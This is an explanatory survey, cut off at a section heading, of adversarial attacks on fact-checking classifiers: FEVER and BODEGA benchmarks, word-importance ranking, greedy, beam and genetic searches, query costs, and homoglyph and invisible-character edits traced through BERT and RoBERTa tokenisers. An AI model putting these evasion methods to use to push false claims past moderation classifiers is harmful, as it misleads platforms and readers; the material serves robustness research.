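# Character and synonym attacks on fact-checking classifiers

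## Fact-checking classifiers and what counts as an attack on them

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports a written claim. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, and a single claim can take them several hours or days. New claims appear online much faster than that, which is the usual argument for automating at least part of the job. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into three stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases. It leaves out statements like "water is wet", which isn't worth checking, and "I woke up at 7 am today", which has no evidence to check it against. Evidence retrieval searches a trusted collection, often Wikipedia, for passages relevant to the claim. Claim verification compares the claim with those passages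 and gives a verdict, sometimes with a written justification.

Character and synonym attacks mostly target the verdict. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, produces this verdict, and research on attacks calls the classifier under attack the victim. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems assume their evidence is correct. A classifier that reaches the wrong conclusion because it relied on a mistaken encyclopaedia article is still working as designed.

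Much of the research uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built from Wikipedia (*FEVER*, 2018). Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular article and used it to write short claims, each containing a single fact. They then altered those claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping a person or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that justified their choice. For example, the claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" is refuted because Wikipedia lists his estimated worldwide sales as 140 million.

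The dataset's creators checked 227 examples and found 91.2% fully correct. Most of the faults involved incomplete evidence rather than a wrong label. The labeling guidelines were strict. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as Colombian does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships, so annotators had to answer "not enough info". This strictness matters for attacks because a small change of wording can change a claim's correct label.

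A system that takes on the whole FEVER task must find the evidence as well as judge it, and the official FEVER score gives credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returns the right sentences. Attack researchers often skip retrieval. They join the correct sentences into one string and give it to the classifier with the claim, so the classifier only has to judge how the two relate. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which presents the BODEGA benchmark for such attacks, also drops the "not enough info" claims, leaving two labels. This makes experiments clean and comparable, but the results describe a classifier that always receives the right evidence, which Guo and colleagues call unrealistic. An edit that doesn't change this classifier's verdict might still stop a full system from finding the evidence.

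### From text to verdict

A tokeniser first converts the Bowie claim and its evidence from strings of letters into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "only" is usually one token, but the tokeniser may split a rarer name into several. An unfamiliar character can also make it split a word that would otherwise be one token. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and its layers then combine these lists, so that the numbers for "only" in the claim depend on "worldwide" in the evidence. The last layer outputs two scores, one for each verdict.

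Call the score for refuted *a* and the score for supported *b*. A function known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(refuted) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The victim outputs "refuted" when this probability exceeds a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this happens exactly when *a* is larger than *b*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Bowie claim gets *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, so the probability of "refuted" is 0.88. If an edit shifts the scores to 0.9 and 1.1, the probability drops to 0.45 and the verdict flips to "supported". This calculation does not guarantee that two texts that look the same to a reader get similar scores.

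Przybyła and colleagues recorded a case in which changing a single word reversed a classifier's answer on a related task, propaganda detection. The classifier initially labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda, with 94.76% confidence. An attack program tried 26 rewordings. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the label to "no propaganda", with 54.65% confidence. This was enough for the attack to succeed, because any majority changes the verdict.

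### What makes an edited text an adversarial example

Let x be the original text (claim and evidence together), x* the edited text, f the victim, and y the correct verdict. The edited text is an adversarial example if three things hold:

1. f(x*) ≠ f(x): the victim's verdict flips.
2. d(x, x*) ≤ τ: the two texts differ by no more than a set limit τ on some measure of distance d.
3. y(x*) = y(x): the correct verdict is the same as before.

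A program can check whether an edit flipped the classifier's verdict and measure how far the edited text is from the original. Checking whether the correct verdict is still the same is harder, because a person has to understand the edited claim and compare it with the evidence again. Many experiments therefore use similarity as a proxy for an unchanged correct verdict. Przybyła and colleagues state that their framework assumes a very similar text keeps its label, because otherwise people would have to relabel the edited texts for every evaluation.

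A small edit can violate this assumption. Deleting one word from the running example gives "David Bowie sold records in Jamaica". By most measures the text has hardly changed, but worldwide sales no longer refute it. If the victim classifier then stops predicting "refuted", it is right to do so and the attack has failed. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues found that attacks using automatically generated rewriting rules often removed words such as "only" from FEVER claims, which changed the correct label.

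An attack can also make a true claim false. One FEVER claim states that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, and the evidence supports it. In experiments by Przybyła and colleagues, an attack program changed the year to 1987, and the classifier's verdict flipped. The new verdict was correct because the edited claim was false, but an automatic count records the change as a successful attack.

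For refuted claims, *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement that the rewritten claim stay refuted by the same evidence and for the same reason. The team had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrite 400 refuted FEVER claims in five styles. They first counted every rewrite that flipped the classifier's verdict as a success, then counted only the flips where an automatic check could still recover the original falsehood from the new text. One false claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, and Mistral-7B flipped the verdict by changing the date to 2007, the year given in the evidence. In the worst combination, where the model dropped or weakened details, the success rate fell from 78.40% on the first count to 0.27% on the second. The automatic check agrees with human judges on 87.5% of rewrites, so the second figure is approximate, but no plausible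 error in the check could close that gap.

Such slips can happen much more easily when a language model freely rewrites a claim than when an attack swaps one letter for a look-alike. A look-alike character doesn't change the meaning of the claim about Bowie. Synonym substitution is more likely to change a claim's meaning, because the replacement may be a synonym only in another sense of the word.

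### What the attacker knows, edits and wants

Published attacks differ widely in what they let the attacker see. At one extreme is the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how strongly each part of the input affects the score. This is unrealistic for someone trying to get past a platform's filter. Companies rarely publish such models and probably update them often, as Przybyła and colleagues point out.

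An attacker with less access can submit texts and read the classifier's answers. Each submission is a query. The common term "black box" does not specify whether the answer includes the probability or just the verdict, but the difference matters a great deal. An attacker who sees that an edit has lowered the probability of "refuted" from 0.88 to 0.70 knows to keep it and look for another, while one who sees only "refuted" both times has learned very little. BODEGA reveals the probabilities, describes the victim classifier's general design, provides the training data and sets no limit on queries. BODEGA calls this setting "grey-box" and concedes that platforms currently disclose almost none of this information. An ordinary user could observe something closer to a bare verdict, such as whether the post stays up, and would be likely to attract attention by posting hundreds of variants of one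 falsehood.

Some attackers get no feedback at all. Cen and colleagues allow one attempt per claim and style, and the attacker never sees the victim's response. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, which seems the most realistic of these. The attacker practises on a substitute fact-checker, with as many queries as needed, and submits only the finished text to the real one. This works to the extent that the two systems share weaknesses. Przybyła and colleagues expect them to, because developers keep building on the same few pretrained models. Success rates obtained with free access to scores are best read as the results of a stress test that a system's owner could run, and as a high estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

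A second assumption concerns which part of the text the attacker can change. Whoever posts a claim controls its wording, but papers disagree on whether the attacker can also edit the evidence. BODEGA allows edits to both. In one of its successful attacks, changing a comma in the evidence to a question mark flipped the verdict on the unchanged claim "Sabbir Khan directed a movie". Przybyła and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that fact-checkers commonly rely on Wikipedia, which suffers vandalism and even entire hoax articles. Ou and colleagues counter that tampering with sources is often unrealistic once a system searches the open web, so they let the attacker edit only the claim.

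Both positions have merit. Planting new documents can do serious damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) contaminated between 3.1% and 7.4% of their corpora with misleading evidence and cut verification performance by up to 46.9% in relative terms. But that attack adds fluent false documents. Inserting a question mark into the exact sentence a fact-checker will retrieve, and having it remain there until retrieval, is a less plausible goal. Results from claim-only attacks are the better guide to what someone who writes a false post could do, and figures that include edits to the evidence probably overstate the danger from that person.

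What counts as a successful attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the edit flips the victim's verdict, even if the victim now refutes a true claim or corrects an initial mistake. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim correctly refutes a false claim before the edit and answers "supported" after it, which is the flip a spreader of falsehoods wants. An author who controls only the claim has no obvious reason to want a true statement refuted, so the confusion rate (the share of attacked texts whose verdict flips) from an untargeted test includes flips that help nobody. Untargeted tests are still a fair way to measure how brittle a classifier is.

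When the victim classifier can also output "not enough info", researchers must decide whether that verdict counts as a successful attack. Cen and colleagues count any move away from "refuted" as a success, provided the text still conveys the falsehood. Whether this would satisfy a real attacker depends on what the platform does with undecided claims. On platforms that use classifiers to decide which posts a human moderator sees, an undecided verdict might keep a false post out of the queue, or it might be what sends the post to a moderator.

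### The first tests on fact verification

FEVER's creators ran a public contest on the dataset in 2018, and the best system reached a FEVER score of 64.21% (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). The systems might have learned the annotators' habits, so Thorne and Vlachos (2019) tested for this in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*. They found the most frequent word pairs in the training claims ("is a", "directed by", "was born") and wrote 65 rules for rewriting claims built on such patterns. The rules produced 29,495 new claims from 2,708 originals.

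One example is the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*; the evidence names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer. One kind of rewriting rule keeps the claim's meaning and produces "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which the evidence still refutes. The other kinds negate the claim, so it becomes true and the correct label changes to supported. Only the meaning-preserving rules produce adversarial examples in the sense defined above, because a model that fails on a negated claim does so by keeping its old verdict when it should change it. Label accuracy fell by 11 to 29 percentage points across six complete systems. The meaning-preserving rules alone lowered it by 15 to 28 points for the four leading systems of the 2018 contest.

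In a fuller study the same year, the one that found rules deleting "only", Thorne and colleagues made correctness part of the score. They defined an attack's *potency* as the average shortfall from a perfect FEVER score across all systems, multiplied by the share of the attack's claims that were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. They estimated that share by reading about 100 claims from each attack.

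| Source of the claims | Potency before correction (%) | Correct claims (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified FEVER claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| Automatically learned rules (best version) | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| Synonyms plus back-translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The last row shows an early attack similar to the synonym attacks that followed. The program replaced nouns and adjectives with entries from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, then translated the sentence into another language and back. Before the correction, it appeared to be the strongest attack, but only 34% of its claims were sound, and after the correction it scored lower than unaltered claims. The 34% doesn't measure only whether the claims kept their meaning, because some were unsound due to bad grammar or a name replaced by a pronoun. Still,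 synonyms for the wrong sense of a word were among the main faults.

The second contest, FEVER 2.0, organized this kind of testing into three phases. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes how "builders" submitted fact-checkers, "breakers" wrote up to 1,000 claims meant to defeat them, and "fixers" tried to repair the damage. Twice a day, breakers could submit 50 claims and see how each of eight systems scored, a limit closer to real life than unlimited queries. They could write new claims instead of editing old ones, so many of their successes were errors on hard questions, with no original verdict to flip. One team changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005". The qualifying entry with the highest potency, 66.83%, relied mainly on GPT-2, an early text generator, to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages.

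Every system scored lower on the breakers' claims than on ordinary claims. The organisers measured *resilience*, a system's average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, with more weight given to breakers whose claims were more often correct. The highest resilience was 37.31%, from a system that scored 57.36% on ordinary claims. The system with the highest ordinary score, 68.46%, had a resilience of 35.82%. Only one team entered the repair phase, and it raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%.

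Word replacement made up a small part of the contest but was effective. On 71 such claims that the organisers had accepted as correct, the eight systems gave the right label 29% of the time on average, compared with 52% on claims that required combining facts about several entities. The breakers could test claims before choosing which to submit, so the 29% figure shows that damaging replacements existed but gives little indication of how common they were.

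Thorne and colleagues excluded character edits from these early tests because a deliberate typing error made a claim incorrect under FEVER's guidelines, even if readers could still understand it. Later researchers dropped that objection. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2025) lists 38 published attacks on the claim, 22 of which change characters or words.

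## Choosing which words to change

Attacks that swap letters or words need a way to choose where to make the swap. If each of the seven words in "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" had ten possible replacements, an attacker could write 11⁷ (about 19 million) versions of the claim. That is too many to submit, so published attacks search only a small part of them.

The search for words to change depends little on the kind of edit. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked the same credibility classifiers, some of which were trained for fact-checking. One team used the same search procedure for look-alike letters and for replacement words from a language model (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024, *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*).

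### Ranking words by importance

Most searches begin by finding the words on which the victim's verdict depends. The attacker hides one word behind a placeholder token, submits the text and notes how far the score for the original verdict falls. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024), in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, write the importance of a word wᵢ as

I(wᵢ) = o_y(S) − o_y(S∖wᵢ)

where S is the text, S∖wᵢ is the same text with that word hidden, and o_y is the victim's score for verdict y before softmax turns it into a probability. In the earlier illustration, the Bowie claim scored 2 for refuted and 0 for supported. The numbers below are also invented, and they leave the score for supported at 0 throughout.

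| Hidden word | Score for refuted | Importance | P(refuted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 2.0 | | 0.88 |
| only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Jamaica | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| sold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| records | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Bowie | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| David | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| in | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.89 |

The attacker would start with "only" and then try "Jamaica". Hiding "in" makes the victim slightly more confident, so an edit there would probably be wasted. The ranking takes eight queries, one for the intact claim and one for each word. An attacker who can also edit the evidence has more words to rank. Roadhouse and colleagues report that the fact-checking texts in the contest average 38 words, so ranking the words in a text of that length takes about 39 queries.

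A good classifier's verdict should depend on the same words as the truth of the claim. Without "only", the evidence no longer refutes the claim about Bowie, so removing the word should change the classifier's output sharply. Ranking words by this effect suits an attacker who uses look-alike letters, because readers still see "only", but it is a problem for an attacker who replaces words, because the highest-ranked words are the ones whose replacement is most likely to change the correct verdict.

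Ranking words one at a time also misses words that provide the same evidence. The evidence on Bowie mentions sales "worldwide" and calls him one of the "world's best-selling" artists. If an attack masks either phrase, the other still contradicts the claim, so both can look unimportant. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier attacks. Some attacks delete the word instead of masking it. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects that deletion changes the context of all the remaining words, which distorts the measurement.

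Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried LIME, a tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, as an alternative to masking. LIME submits many altered copies of a text to the classifier and fits a simple model to the outputs to give each word a weight. On fact-checking texts, it identified better words to change than masking did when the attacked classifier was BERT or RoBERTa, two pretrained language models. Masking worked better against a BiLSTM, an older and much smaller network. LIME uses 5,000 altered copies per text by default. The team cut this to 500 without losing performance, but that is still more than ten times as many as masking every word requires for an average fact-checking text.

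A word can also matter a great deal to the verdict and yet have no replacement that does any damage. PWWS, a synonym attack that Ren, Deng and colleagues published in 2019, takes this into account. It first measures each word's saliency, the fall in probability when the word is hidden. It then tests the available synonyms for each word and records ΔPᵢ, the largest fall that any of them causes. The words with the highest value of

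Hᵢ = softmax(saliency)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

come first. In the Bowie example, hiding "only" lowers the probability by 0.28 and hiding "records" lowers it by 0.05. Softmax over the seven words gives them weights of 0.173 and 0.137. Suppose the best synonym for "only" lowers the probability by just 0.05, while the best synonym for "records" lowers it by 0.12. Then H is 0.009 for "only" and 0.016 for "records", and PWWS edits "records" first.

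The two weights are close because softmax flattens small differences, so the order depends largely on the measured effect of the synonym. Liu, Xu and colleagues note the same flattening in their own ranking, especially for long texts. PWWS's order is better informed, but PWWS must test every synonym of every word before it makes an edit.

### Combining edits

One edit is often not enough, and the simplest way to combine several is a greedy search. Roadhouse and colleagues' version works as follows:

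1. Take the most important word and generate variants of it, at most 50 in the look-alike version.
2. Submit the text with each variant in turn, and stop if the verdict flips.
3. If none of them flips it, keep the variant that lowered the score most and move on to the next word.

In the example, altering "only" might lower the probability of "refuted" from 0.88 to 0.70, and then altering "Jamaica" might lower it to 0.45 and flip the verdict. The team found that the attack worked less well when it discarded changes that lowered the probability without flipping the verdict.

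Greedy search takes little computation because it never revisits an earlier choice, but this also makes it miss some flips. Suppose one variant of "only" lowers the probability to 0.70 and another lowers it to 0.74. Greedy search keeps the first. But the effect of each edit depends on the other words, so the best edit to "Jamaica" might lower the probability only to 0.55 with the first variant and to 0.48 with the second, which would flip the prediction. Greedy search can also keep early edits that later ones have made unnecessary. Another team in the contest, OpenFact, compared candidate edits at different positions and chose the one that lowered the probability most, instead of relying on a ranking. It replaced between one and seven words, and if this attack failed, it ran a different one.

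*SINAI at CheckThat! 2024* (Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías et al., 2024) uses two brute-force searches that skip the ranking. The search "without memory" changes the first word, submits the text, restores the word if the verdict is the same, and moves on to the next. It can find only verdict changes that need a single edit, but nearly 20% of the team's attacks during development succeeded that way. The search "with memory" leaves each failed edit in place, so edits accumulate until the verdict changes or the text ends. It can find changes that need several edits, but it also keeps edits that make the classifier more confident in its original answer, because it checks only the verdict.

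The order of the text also matters. BODEGA puts the evidence before the claim, so a search with memory that starts at the beginning will have altered the whole passage about Bowie's sales before it reaches "only" in the claim. On short texts, the team ran the search without memory first and used the search with memory only if the first failed. Together, the two searches need at most about two queries per word. On news articles and rumour threads, the team ran only the search without memory, to save time.

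BeamAttack, the method of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, keeps several partly edited texts at once. It works through the words in order of importance. At each word it tries *b* options on every text it has kept, submits the results to the classifier and keeps the *k* texts that have moved furthest towards the other verdict. Greedy search is the special case *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, the search in the example would have kept both variants of "only" and found the flip at 0.48. The options include leaving the word alone and removing it, so the search doesn't have to keep a useless edit.

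BeamAttack also continues after the first flip to collect a set number of successful texts, usually ten, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original. It can still miss a flip if the first steps towards it fall outside the best *k*. A wider beam makes this less likely, but the search requires *k* × *b* queries for each word after the first. On propaganda sentences, a beam of 100 needed 16,500 queries per text, and the team chose a beam of 60.

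Genetic search starts with a population of copies of the text, each with different random replacements, rather than changing words in a fixed order. It submits every copy to the victim, and those that lower the score most are the most likely to become parents. A child takes each word from one parent or the other and may then be changed again at random. A copy with an altered "records" and a copy with an altered "Jamaica" can therefore produce a child with both edits, even if a ranking would never have combined them. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024* (Demirok, Mergen and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to choose the words and then changed them in several ways, including with look-alike letters. However, every copy in every generation requires a query. Przybyła and colleagues found that the genetic attack in BODEGA worked well on short texts but became impractical on news articles.

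Particle swarm search also works with a group of edited texts, called particles. Each has a "velocity", which sets how likely it is to change further. Each particle moves towards the best text it has found and the best text the whole group has found. A good combination of edits spreads quickly this way, but the group may gather around a text that is better than its neighbours but never flips the verdict.

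### When the attacker sees more than a score, or less

Except for brute force, all of these searches need a score to tell them whether an edit has helped. An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid most of the trial and error by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each input number should move to increase the model's error. Let *e* be the list of numbers for the current character or word, *e′* the list for a possible replacement and *g* the gradient. Then

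change in error ≈ (e′ − e) · g

An attacker who has the model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible swap with one gradient calculation, while an attacker without them would need a query for each swap. The estimates are exact only for tiny changes to the input, and replacing one symbol with another is a larger change, so the attacker still has to run the model on the best candidates. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues published in 2018, uses these estimates to choose character swaps and a beam search to combine them.

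*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova et al., 2020) uses a fact-checking model's gradients to search for universal triggers, words that push many different claims from one verdict to another. Once an attacker finds a trigger, they can reuse it without searching again. However, a common trigger for turning "supported" into "refuted" was "none", and adding it usually makes the claim false, so the new verdict is correct.

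The revised search therefore also favoured triggers that a second model judged to preserve the claim's meaning. GPT-2 then wrote new claims containing these triggers, and the fact-checking model did 23.8% worse on them than on the original FEVER claims. The result shows that such words exist, but because the claims were newly written, it does not measure how often inserting a trigger into an existing claim would flip its verdict.

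An attacker who sees only the verdict cannot rank words by their effect on the probability. In the table for the Bowie claim, hiding "only" lowers the probability of "refuted" to 0.60, and hiding any other word has a smaller effect, but the classifier's verdict is "refuted" all seven times. Many earlier verdict-only attacks start from a heavily altered text that already gets a different verdict and work back towards the original. Liang and colleagues consider this wasteful because the search begins so far from the original.

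Their method, PivotAttack, starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that holds the verdict in place. To test a set, it leaves those words alone, hides others at random and counts how often the verdict stays the same. If the victim still answers "refuted" almost every time that "only" and "Jamaica" survive, those two words are the pivot set. In symbols, the attack estimates

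p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where x is the original text and z is a randomly altered copy that preserves every word in S. It looks for the smallest set for which p_S is very likely to exceed a chosen threshold. It builds the set one word at a time, which lets it find words that matter only in combination, and spends its queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. Then it replaces the pivot words with synonyms.

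Liang and colleagues tested PivotAttack on textual entailment, where a classifier judges whether one text follows from another, but not on fact-checking. Entailment is the closest common task to claim verification. With 100 queries per text against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 25.8% of examples from one dataset, and on 47.7% and 54.8% from two parts of another. The best competing attack reached 25.5%, 46.5% and 54.0%, so PivotAttack is only slightly better. For fact-checking, it matters more that several verdict-only attacks do this well with 100 queries. PivotAttack was also much more successful on short texts, fooling the classifier on 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, and FEVER claims with their evidence are short.

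If the attacker gets no useful output from the victim model, it has to search on a substitute model. SEP-Attack, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses four substitutes and weights them differently in different runs, since no one knows in advance which most resembles the victim. In each run it ranks the words, replaces them in order and deliberately changes more than the limit allows. It then restores the original words that matter least until the text is within the limit. This corrects some of the mistakes that a greedy search would leave.

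SEP-Attack selects the resulting texts that still fool the substitutes after small further changes, on the theory that a fragile success is less likely to carry over to another model. It submits the best ten to the victim and counts a success if any of them works, so it does use queries, but the answers don't guide the search. On film reviews it succeeded 70.2% of the time against BERT, compared with 63.1% for the best competitor, which had 100 queries. Against Google's commercial sentiment classifier it reached 75.3%, compared with 37.1%. These tests measured sentiment, where many words in a review carry the same opinion. A verdict on a claim depends on how the claim relates to its evidence, so these results are weak evidence that the same edits would transfer between fact-checkers.

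An attacker can also train a substitute model on the victim's labels. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, did this with just 50 texts and used the substitute to choose the edits. Using one query per text after training, the attack changed an average of 45.53% of the labels that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave on an emotion dataset. With five attempts, it changed 69.43%. However, the dataset has six emotions and any change of label counted, which is an easier target than a flip between two opposite verdicts.

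XARELLO learns from earlier attacks instead. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion presented it in *Know Thine Enemy* (2024) as a model of a persistent adversary who repeatedly attacks the same misinformation classifier. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for successful ones and gradually becomes more likely to choose them. Here the actions are edits, and what the program learns on one text helps it choose edits on the next. This training uses up queries to the classifier. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which describes an attack that rewrites claims with language models, rejects reinforcement learning partly because commercial services limit how often a customer can submit texts and charge for each one. That objection is weaker for someone with thousands of claims to post than for someone with one, because the cost of training can be spread over all of them.

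### The cost in queries

Przybyła and colleagues counted how many queries the attacks in BODEGA made on 405 fact-checking texts. The figures below are averages over four victim classifiers and include texts where the attack failed.

| Attack | What it changes | How it searches | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | Importance ranking | 54 |
| BAE | Words | Importance ranking | 79 |
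| TextFooler | Words | Greedy, by importance | 110 |
| SememePSO | Words | Particle swarm | 145 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | Greedy, by importance | 153 |
| PWWS | Words | Greedy, by weighted saliency | 226 |
| Genetic | Words | Genetic | 846 |

DeepWordBug and PWWS use about the same number of queries whichever classifier they attack. DeepWordBug used 54 against both BERT and the BiLSTM, and PWWS used 225 against BERT and 222 against the BiLSTM. This would make sense if they make most of their queries for measurements before the first edit, since the number would then depend mostly on the length of the text. The genetic attack's query count depends on how soon it succeeds, and it used 841 queries against the BiLSTM and 1,215 against BERT. All the attacks ran with their default settings except BERT-ATTACK, which ran without its step for trying combinations of word pieces because that step is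 very slow on long documents. The table therefore compares particular programs, not the best that each kind of search could do.

BeamAttack needs even more queries, averaging 1,391 against BERT and 1,549 against the BiLSTM on fact-checking. It needed only 499 against a RoBERTa model that the contest organisers had trained to resist attacks, but the team chose different settings for each victim, so the lower figure doesn't prove that this model was easier to attack. These query counts are practical in the laboratory, where an attack on one fact-checking text took about eight seconds against BERT. More queries don't always flip more verdicts. The genetic attack used over five times as many queries as BERT-ATTACK and flipped slightly fewer verdicts.

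BODEGA sets no limit on queries because real services' limits vary so much. A cap of 100 per text would rule out BeamAttack and the genetic attack at their usual settings. It would still allow DeepWordBug on most fact-checking texts, both forms of brute force on an average one, and verdict-only attacks like PivotAttack. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) presents an attack designed for limited queries. A language model first rephrases the text, then the attack splits the rephrasing into small changes and combines them with a beam search. The search has far fewer combinations to test because it uses only the changes the language model proposed.

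With a limit of ten queries, an attacker could no longer rank the words of an average text with its evidence. An attacker who edits only the claim has far fewer words to rank. Ranking the seven words of the Bowie claim takes eight queries, which leaves two for edits. With a limit of 50, the same attacker would have 42 attempts left, but still only seven words to try them on. The averages in the table therefore probably overstate how many queries a claim-only attack needs, and the accompanying success rates overstate how often it would work. With fewer than ten queries, an attacker would have to rely mostly on preparation elsewhere, using a substitute model, a reusable trigger or experience from earlier attacks. Limiting queries to the victim does not restrict practice on a substitute model.

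## Look-alike and invisible characters

After using a search to choose a target word, such as "only", the attacker needs an edit that changes the word for the classifier but not for the reader. Character attacks do this by exploiting how computers store text. Computers store characters as numbers, and different numbers can produce the same shape on screen.

### Codes, bytes and shapes

Almost all text online follows Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number, called its code point. Latin "a" has the code point U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. Most fonts draw the two identically, but Unicode gives them separate code points because they belong to different alphabets. An encoding, usually UTF-8, turns each code point into one to four bytes for storage, with Latin "a" taking one byte and Cyrillic "а" taking two.

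*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on search engines, describes how a computer displays stored text. The computer turns the bytes back into code points and carries out any instructions among them, such as one to write from right to left. It then takes a glyph, the drawn shape of a character, from the current font. A text classifier works on the code points or bytes, not the glyphs, so it has no information about which characters look alike, and a display instruction is another character in its input.

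Characters with the same or nearly the same glyph are homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. Fraudsters swapped in homoglyphs long before researchers tested them on classifiers. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues trace this back to July 2000, when a fake PayPal site used a capital "I" as the last letter of "paypal" in its address. They also typed "paypal" into Google Translate with a Cyrillic "а" and got the Russian word for "father".

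Unicode normalisation merges alternative ways of storing the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one code point or two. It doesn't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that NFKC, a common form of normalisation, made no difference to a homoglyph attack.

### One altered word in two tokenisers

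BERT's tokeniser cleans the text before splitting it. The source code on docs.rs for *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a library of the most common tokenisers, shows that this step deletes every character that Unicode classes as control, format, private-use or unassigned, except tabs and line breaks. It replaces those, and unusual spaces, with ordinary spaces. By default it also converts capitals to lower case and strips accents. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, which reproduces BERT's original cleaning step, strips accents only for "uncased" models, which ignore capitals. Hugging Face's code for BERT also strips accents only when lower-casing is on, unless the user chooses otherwise.

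An uncased BERT converts "ónly" to "only", so adding an accent does not disguise the word. Its cleaning step also deletes format characters, including the zero-width space, an invisible character that marks where a line may break, so inserting one does not change the model's input. But no step converts letters from one alphabet to another, so a Cyrillic "о" in "only" remains.

The second stage, WordPiece, finds the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this for the rest of the word. TensorFlow's version puts a special prefix on pieces that continue a word and replaces a word it can't match with a single unknown token. If the vocabulary contains a Cyrillic "о", the altered word might become "о", "-n" and "-ly", with hyphens standing for the prefix. If it doesn't, the whole word becomes the unknown token. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Class WordpieceTokenizer*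 page, every capitalised word also becomes the unknown token for an uncased model if this stage runs without the cleaning step.

RoBERTa's tokeniser starts from bytes instead. Its vocabulary contains all 256 possible byte values, along with common sequences of them, so it can represent any text without an unknown token. Written normally, "only" is one token. With a Cyrillic "о", the word starts with two bytes that rarely appear next to English letters. The tokeniser may join them into a token for the Cyrillic letter, but it can't produce the token for "only". It also has no cleaning step like BERT's, so a zero-width space reaches the model as three extra bytes.

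The table shows what happens to "only" in both systems. The last two edits use control characters. The second-to-last stores the letters backwards between codes that make the screen reverse them again, and the last adds a letter followed by a backspace.

| Edit to "only" | BERT, after cleaning | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | only | One common token |
| Cyrillic "о" | Still altered; fragments or the unknown token | Two bytes for "о", then pieces of "nly" |
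| Zero-width space in the middle | only | "on", three bytes, "ly" |
| Letters stored backwards | ylno | Direction codes around "ylno" |
| Extra "x" and a backspace | onxly | "onx", one byte, "ly" |

BERT's cleaning therefore fully undoes attacks that use zero-width characters, but not those that use the other invisible characters. It deletes the direction codes but leaves the letters in the wrong order, and it deletes the backspace but leaves the "x" that the backspace would have removed from the screen.

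An unknown token affects the model in almost the same way as masking the word, so the importance ranking should be a good guide to where a homoglyph will have the most effect. The effect of fragments is harder to predict because each one carries associations from other words.

### The experiments in *Bad Characters*

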